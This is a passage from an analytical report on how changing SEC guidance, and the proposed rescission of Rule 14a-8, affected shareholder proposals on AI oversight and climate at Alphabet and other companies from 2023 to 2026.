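Some of the improvement in 2023 may have come from companies choosing their cases more carefully. They submitted about a quarter fewer requests after their poor results in 2022, and Gerber and Adams warned that this could make staff look more lenient than they were. That explanation is weaker for 2024, when requests rose by 53% and the success rate rose again.

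A union campaign also raised companies' success rate in 2024. Pension funds affiliated with the carpenters' union filed proposals on directors' resignations. SEC staff ruled on 21 of them and let companies exclude 19, mostly because the proposals would have broken state law. Without that campaign, the success rate would still have been about 66%.

Gibson Dunn puts more weight on how shareholders drafted their proposals. Companies' success rate when they argued micromanagement rose from 31% in 2023 to 66% in 2024, which the firm attributes at least partly to more prescriptive requests. Staff allowed companies to exclude ten climate proposals on this ground, all of them focused on cutting greenhouse gas emissions. SLB 14L may have contributed by encouraging shareholders to ask for more than staff would accept.

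Staff also seem to have become stricter with shareholders in applying the same bulletin. In 2022 they refused to let an insurer exclude a proposal that it stop underwriting new fossil fuel projects. A year later they let the same company exclude a nearly identical proposal on the grounds that it sought to micromanage the company.

SLB 14L alone therefore does not explain a proposal's survival. The AI transparency proposals survived in a season when companies won most of their ordinary business arguments, probably in part because the proposals left so much to management. Staff also ruled against Amazon on facial recognition proposals in 2019, under the older, company-specific guidance.

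## What has changed since the SEC withdrew the 2021 guidance?

SEC staff made AI proposals easier to exclude in February 2025, stopped judging most exclusions that November, and stopped answering companies altogether in August 2026. In September 2026 the SEC proposed to rescind Rule 14a-8, but the rule was still in force at the start of December. Alphabet still put at least three proposals about AI or its energy use to a vote each year in 2025 and 2026.

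### What SLB 14M changed

On 12 February 2025, SEC staff issued SLB 14M and withdrew SLB 14L. They went back to asking whether an issue was significant to the company that received the proposal, rather than to society at large. Morrison Foerster's *Back to the Future* describes the new bulletin as largely a return to the guidance of 2017 to 2019. However, staff did not bring back the expectation that a company's board would supply its own analysis of the issue, though a company could still offer one.

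Staff also returned to their older, broader reading of micromanagement and soon applied it to familiar requests. According to Proxy Preview's *2025 Update on SEC Rules for Shareholder Proposals* (2025), companies excluded lobbying disclosure proposals of a kind staff had allowed since at least 2011.

Companies could also use the economic relevance exclusion more easily, because proponents again had to connect a social or ethical issue to a significant effect on the company itself.

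The bulletin came out mid-season, after many companies had sent in their no-action requests. Staff let them add arguments to pending requests, as Covington's *Guidance Bolsters Ability to Exclude Proposals Under Economic Relevance and Ordinary Business* (2025) explains. Proponents could answer those arguments, but most filing deadlines for spring meetings had passed, so it was too late to redesign proposals they had written with SLB 14L in mind.

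### Why an AI proposal could fail at a retailer and survive at Alphabet

Suppose a shareholder asks both Alphabet and a clothing retailer to report each year on how their use of AI affects people's rights. The retailer buys software that forecasts demand and answers routine questions from customers. Under SLB 14L, the shareholder could have defended both proposals by pointing to the public debate about AI. Under SLB 14M, the retailer can reply that AI may be important to society but isn't especially important to a business that sells clothes.

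The retailer could also try the economic relevance exclusion, but its 5% thresholds are awkward to apply to a tool like forecasting software, which earns no revenue itself but influences almost everything the company sells. The retailer would argue that its spending on AI is tiny, and the shareholder would respond that the relevant figure is the sales that depend on AI.

To win, the shareholder would need facts about this retailer. If the retailer scanned shoppers' faces in every store, or used software to reject job applicants, and had been sued over it, the shareholder could argue that AI was a significant issue for the company. A proposal about that one practice would probably be safer than one about AI in general.

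At Alphabet, the shareholder could quote the company itself to show that AI was significant to its business. When it opposed an AI proposal in 2026, Alphabet told shareholders that AI was "fundamental" to its core operations and could affect risks including privacy, competition, children's welfare and human rights. Its annual report also warned that unintended consequences of its AI tools could harm its financial results. Apple would also help a shareholder make this case if it repeated its 2024 argument that AI was part of virtually every product it made.

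Alphabet would still have a case, since it could argue from the Wal-Mart decision that choices about a company's core business belong to its managers. The shareholder would have to focus the proposal on a policy issue, such as discrimination or privacy, and avoid product decisions.

### AI proposals in the 2025 season

In January 2025, shortly before the rules changed, Amazon used the ordinary process to seek to exclude a proposal about how it would meet its climate commitments as AI increased its demand for energy. The proposal still reached the ballot, but staff may not have considered the subject significant, because a company can also withdraw its request. Even so, the proposal would have had a good chance under a company-specific test, since Amazon runs one of the world's largest data centre businesses.

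At Alphabet's 2025 meeting, shareholders voted on a proposal from a coalition led by SHARE, a Canadian group that represents investors. SHARE's *Alphabet urged to address AI-related risks of targeted ads* (2025) says the coalition wanted an independent assessment of how the company's AI-driven advertising affected human rights. The proposal won 14.3% of the vote, according to PRI's *Report on Human Rights Impact of AI Driven Advertising Practices*. The ballot also included the proposal on data used for AI, which won about 12%, and one from Trillium on climate goals and data centres.

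PRI counted 23 AI resolutions filed across the market for 2025, up from 12 in 2024 and eight in 2023. Many of the 2025 resolutions requested changes in how boards oversaw AI, while the 2024 ones had mostly requested reports. Support ranged from 2% to 18%, slightly lower than the year before. SLB 14M probably had little effect on the number filed that season, because investors would have submitted most of their proposals before it came out.

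### Staff stop judging exclusions

On 17 November 2025, SEC staff announced that they would not respond to most no-action requests in the season ending 30 September 2026, or to older unanswered requests. They cited a backlog of other filings after a long government shutdown and the large body of guidance already available to companies and shareholders (SEC, 2025).

Staff made one exception, for requests under Rule 14a-8(i)(1), which lets a company exclude a proposal that is improper under state law. SEC chairman Paul Atkins had suggested in a speech that October that Delaware law might not entitle shareholders to vote on advisory proposals. If staff had accepted that argument, companies incorporated in Delaware could have used it to exclude almost any proposal, whatever its subject, but no company asked staff to accept it.

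On every other ground, a company could still get a short letter stating that staff would not object if it left the proposal out. It only had to declare, without qualification, that it had a reasonable basis for doing so. Staff did not check whether this was true. They also said a company could have a reasonable basis even if staff had previously refused to let another company exclude a similar proposal. An investor could still cite the Apple and Disney letters in negotiations or in court, but a company that ignored them no longer risked an adverse ruling from staff.

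The Council of Institutional Investors, whose members include large pension funds, asked the SEC to abandon the policy by the end of the season, but SEC staff extended it. On 14 August 2026 they ended both the state-law exception and the "no objection" letters (SEC, *Updated Statement Regarding the Division of Corporation Finance’s Role*, 2026), and they gave no date for resuming replies.

Gibson Dunn's *SEC Division of Corporation Finance Withdraws Indefinitely from the Shareholder Proposal Process* advises companies to explain their reasons, and cite recent authority where possible, in the notices they must still send, because investors, proxy advisers and perhaps a judge will read them.

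### How companies used their new freedom

A company that receives a proposal it dislikes can include it in its proxy statement, negotiate with the proponent, or omit it and risk a lawsuit. Trillium Asset Management's *With Protections for Shareholders Under Pressure, Trillium Takes Innovative Action* (March 2026) reported that most companies were still including proposals that met the rule's requirements. Amazon, however, told investors in January that it would omit their proposal on workers' freedom of association, according to the *Responsible Investments Report 2025*, published by one of the filers.

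Trillium's proposal that BJ's Wholesale Club, a US retailer, step up its efforts to cut greenhouse gas emissions won 30.4% of the vote in 2025, so Trillium filed again for 2026. This time BJ's asked SEC staff for a "no objection" letter. Trillium replied that if BJ's omitted the proposal, Trillium would use the company's bylaws to present it along with four others on corporate governance, and would ask shareholders for their votes directly. BJ's then agreed to include the original proposal in its proxy materials.

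Two days before the meeting, BJ's offered to publish a report on how it would reduce emissions if Trillium withdrew the proposal, and Trillium accepted. Trillium Asset Management's *Q2 2026 Shareholder Advocacy Impact Report* (2026) presents this as a success, which seems fair, since Trillium got the main thing it had asked for. The same threat would be much less effective at Alphabet, where directors and executives control more than half the votes. It is also expensive, and a smaller investor might not be able to make it credibly.

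Atkins argued in July that the season had gone well without the staff. According to *SEC Chairman Signals Reassessment of Rule 14a-8 Regime* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance), he said that companies had excluded proposals at about the same rate as before, that shareholders had filed only six lawsuits over exclusions, and that proxy advisers had not penalised most of the companies involved.

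Those figures suggest that companies did not rush to exclude shareholder proposals, but they are weaker evidence that the exclusions were lawful. A shareholder who thinks an exclusion is improper may decide not to pay for a lawsuit over an advisory vote. The dispute at BJ's, where the company tried to omit a proposal and backed down under threat, would not count as an exclusion or a lawsuit in Atkins's figures.

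### The AI oversight proposal at Alphabet in 2026

Alphabet included several AI proposals on its 2026 ballot, though it could have left them off without asking the SEC. One, from SHARE, revived much of Trillium's 2024 request. SHARE asked Alphabet to amend its Audit Committee's charter to make the committee formally responsible for overseeing AI and its risks to human rights.

Alphabet, meanwhile, published new charters in October 2025 that removed the Audit Committee's responsibility for civil and human rights, which had been in the charter since 2020. In June 2025, the company had settled a lawsuit in which shareholders accused its board of allowing anticompetitive behaviour. It agreed to spend $500 million over ten years on compliance and set up a separate Risk and Compliance Committee, which took over many of the Audit Committee's duties.

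Alphabet said that the full board and three of its committees oversaw AI, and that broad language let them be "nimble and flexible" as risks changed. SHARE welcomed the explanation but pointed out that the company had given it only in response to a shareholder proposal. It argued that when several committees share a responsibility, shareholders can't easily tell which directors to hold accountable. It also noted that in 2025 Google had dropped its commitment not to pursue AI for weapons or certain kinds of surveillance, and shareholders could not tell whether the board had known.

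SHARE had some support for its view that formal oversight is normal. It cited a Glass Lewis survey in which almost half of US investors wanted the board's oversight of AI written into a charter or similar document. Glass Lewis also found that 63% of the 100 largest companies in a major US stock index had assigned AI to a specific committee. SHARE's choice of the Audit Committee is harder to defend, because Alphabet had just moved much of that committee's relevant work to a new one.

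### Why did Trillium change the subject?

Trillium's two latest proposals at Alphabet concerned the climate effects of AI. In December 2024, Trillium filed the first with Zevin Asset Management and the nonprofit As You Sow, asking how the company would meet its 2030 climate goals while building data centres. The proposal won 8.2% of the vote, which As You Sow says equates to 21.6% of independent shareholders' votes. A year later, Trillium requested a report on how Alphabet would keep its climate commitments as AI used more energy. That proposal won 7.35% in June 2026, according to PRI's *Enhanced Disclosure of Climate Transition Plans*, and Trillium puts independent support at 19.6%.

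SLB 14M did not cause the original change of subject, because Trillium filed the first of these proposals two months before SEC staff issued the bulletin. In ImpactAlpha's *Alphabet shareholders ask, can Big Tech scale AI*, Andrea Ranger, Trillium's director of shareholder advocacy, gives Alphabet's emissions as the reason. They had risen 48% since 2019, although the company had promised to halve them by 2030. Ranger found Alphabet's answers in private talks "a little disturbing", and Trillium filed the proposal to get the company to explain its plans publicly, including what it would do if some of them failed. Trillium might also have expected a stricter SEC after the 2024 presidential election, but Ranger does not give that as the reason.

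Trillium could probably have refiled its 2024 AI oversight proposal, since its 7.4% support cleared the 5% required after a first vote. Trillium may have more difficulty with a third climate proposal. It describes the 2026 version as a first-year proposal, but if that version counts as addressing substantially the same subject as the 2025 one, Alphabet could exclude the next because support was below the 15% required after two votes.

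Trillium's proposals at other companies suggest that it has broad interests, not that it is retreating from one contested topic. Its *4Q24 Advocacy Impact Report* (2025) lists climate plans, forced labour and workforce diversity among the subjects Trillium had chosen for 2025. In late 2025 Trillium also filed proposals on political spending at the health insurer Elevance and on pesticides at Target.

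Two other proposals touched on the effects of AI or automated surveillance. At Home Depot, Trillium and other investors asked for a report on the privacy risks of sharing customers' data with third parties, including the police. They were concerned about cameras that read number plates in the company's car parks and about its collection of biometric data. The proposal won 8.9% of the vote. NextEra Energy planned new gas plants to power data centres and had dropped its target of zero carbon emissions by 2045. Trillium asked it for a report on aligning its business with the Paris climate agreement, and that proposal won 34.6%. Neither was about AI governance, as Trillium's 2024 proposal at Alphabet had been.

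### The proposal to rescind Rule 14a-8

On 16 September 2026 the SEC proposed to abolish the rule that had given Trillium access to Alphabet's ballot. State law and companies' governing documents would then determine whether a company had to print a shareholder's proposal.

In *Statement on Proposals to Rescind Rule 14a-8, Amend Rule 14a-4*, Atkins (2026) argues that Congress never authorised the SEC to decide which subjects shareholders may vote on. In his view, changing the ownership thresholds or redefining ordinary business would not fix this, because the SEC would still be making decisions that belong to the states. He adds that the federal rule has discouraged states from writing their own rules, but that competition to attract companies now gives them a good reason to do so.

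Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Malinconico also argues that rescinding the rule would end the "pendulum swing" in the SEC's interpretations whenever the presidency changes hands. The complaint is reasonable, because staff reversed their approach to significance in 2017, 2021 and 2025. But the SEC could stop the swings without abolishing the rule. According to ESG Dive, investors who petitioned the agency before the proposal asked it to consider keeping the rule and ending only the no-action process. Courts would then settle disputes under one federal standard.

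Investors mainly object that the states have nothing ready to replace the rule. Pulitzer Center's *U.S. Regulator Proposes Another Blow to Corporate Transparency* reports that no state currently requires companies to publish shareholder proposals. More than a dozen state treasurers oppose the change. State rules could also be much stricter than the federal one. According to Ballotpedia, Texas lets companies require a proponent to own as much as $1 million of stock, compared with the SEC's minimum of $2,000. That requirement would exclude most individuals but not large pension funds.

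The two sides also disagree about costs. The SEC estimates that rescission would save companies $39.6 million a year, or about $49,000 per proposal. In *Lobby Day*, James McRitchie (2026), who files many proposals himself, objects that the SEC put no dollar value on any of the rule's benefits. He cites research linking the passage of a governance proposal to a 1.3% rise in a company's share price beyond what market movements would predict. That benefit is large if it is real, but it comes from proposals that passed, so it is weak evidence of the value of AI proposals at Alphabet, none of which has come close to a majority.

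A second part of the plan would weaken the tactic that worked for Trillium at BJ's. At present, a company often cannot use the proxies it collects to vote against a proposal that a shareholder raises independently and campaigns for. The SEC acknowledges in *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026) that companies may therefore feel compelled to put such proposals on their own proxy cards. Under the plan, management could vote those proxies as it wished unless the shareholder giving the proxy ticked a box to prevent it. Atkins argues that the box would give shareholders more control, since they cannot currently opt out where companies have this power. McRitchie replies that the SEC would be treating silence as consent.

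The SEC has separately proposed to stop accepting notices of exempt solicitation, the filings that Trillium and SHARE used to publish their arguments to other Alphabet shareholders. It describes this as part of modernising how companies and shareholders communicate (SEC, 2026). Investors could still publish such letters on their own websites, but other shareholders would no longer find them alongside the company's filings.

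Trillium's chief advocacy officer, Jonas Kron, commented on the proposed rescission four days after the SEC announced it. The comment period closed on 20 November, and McRitchie thinks a final vote could come before the 2027 season. He wants the current rule to cover any proposals shareholders have filed by then. If the SEC rescinds the rule, opponents may sue, and *SEC shareholder proposal changes* (Webb and Gambetta, 2026) cites experts who say a court could put the change on hold.
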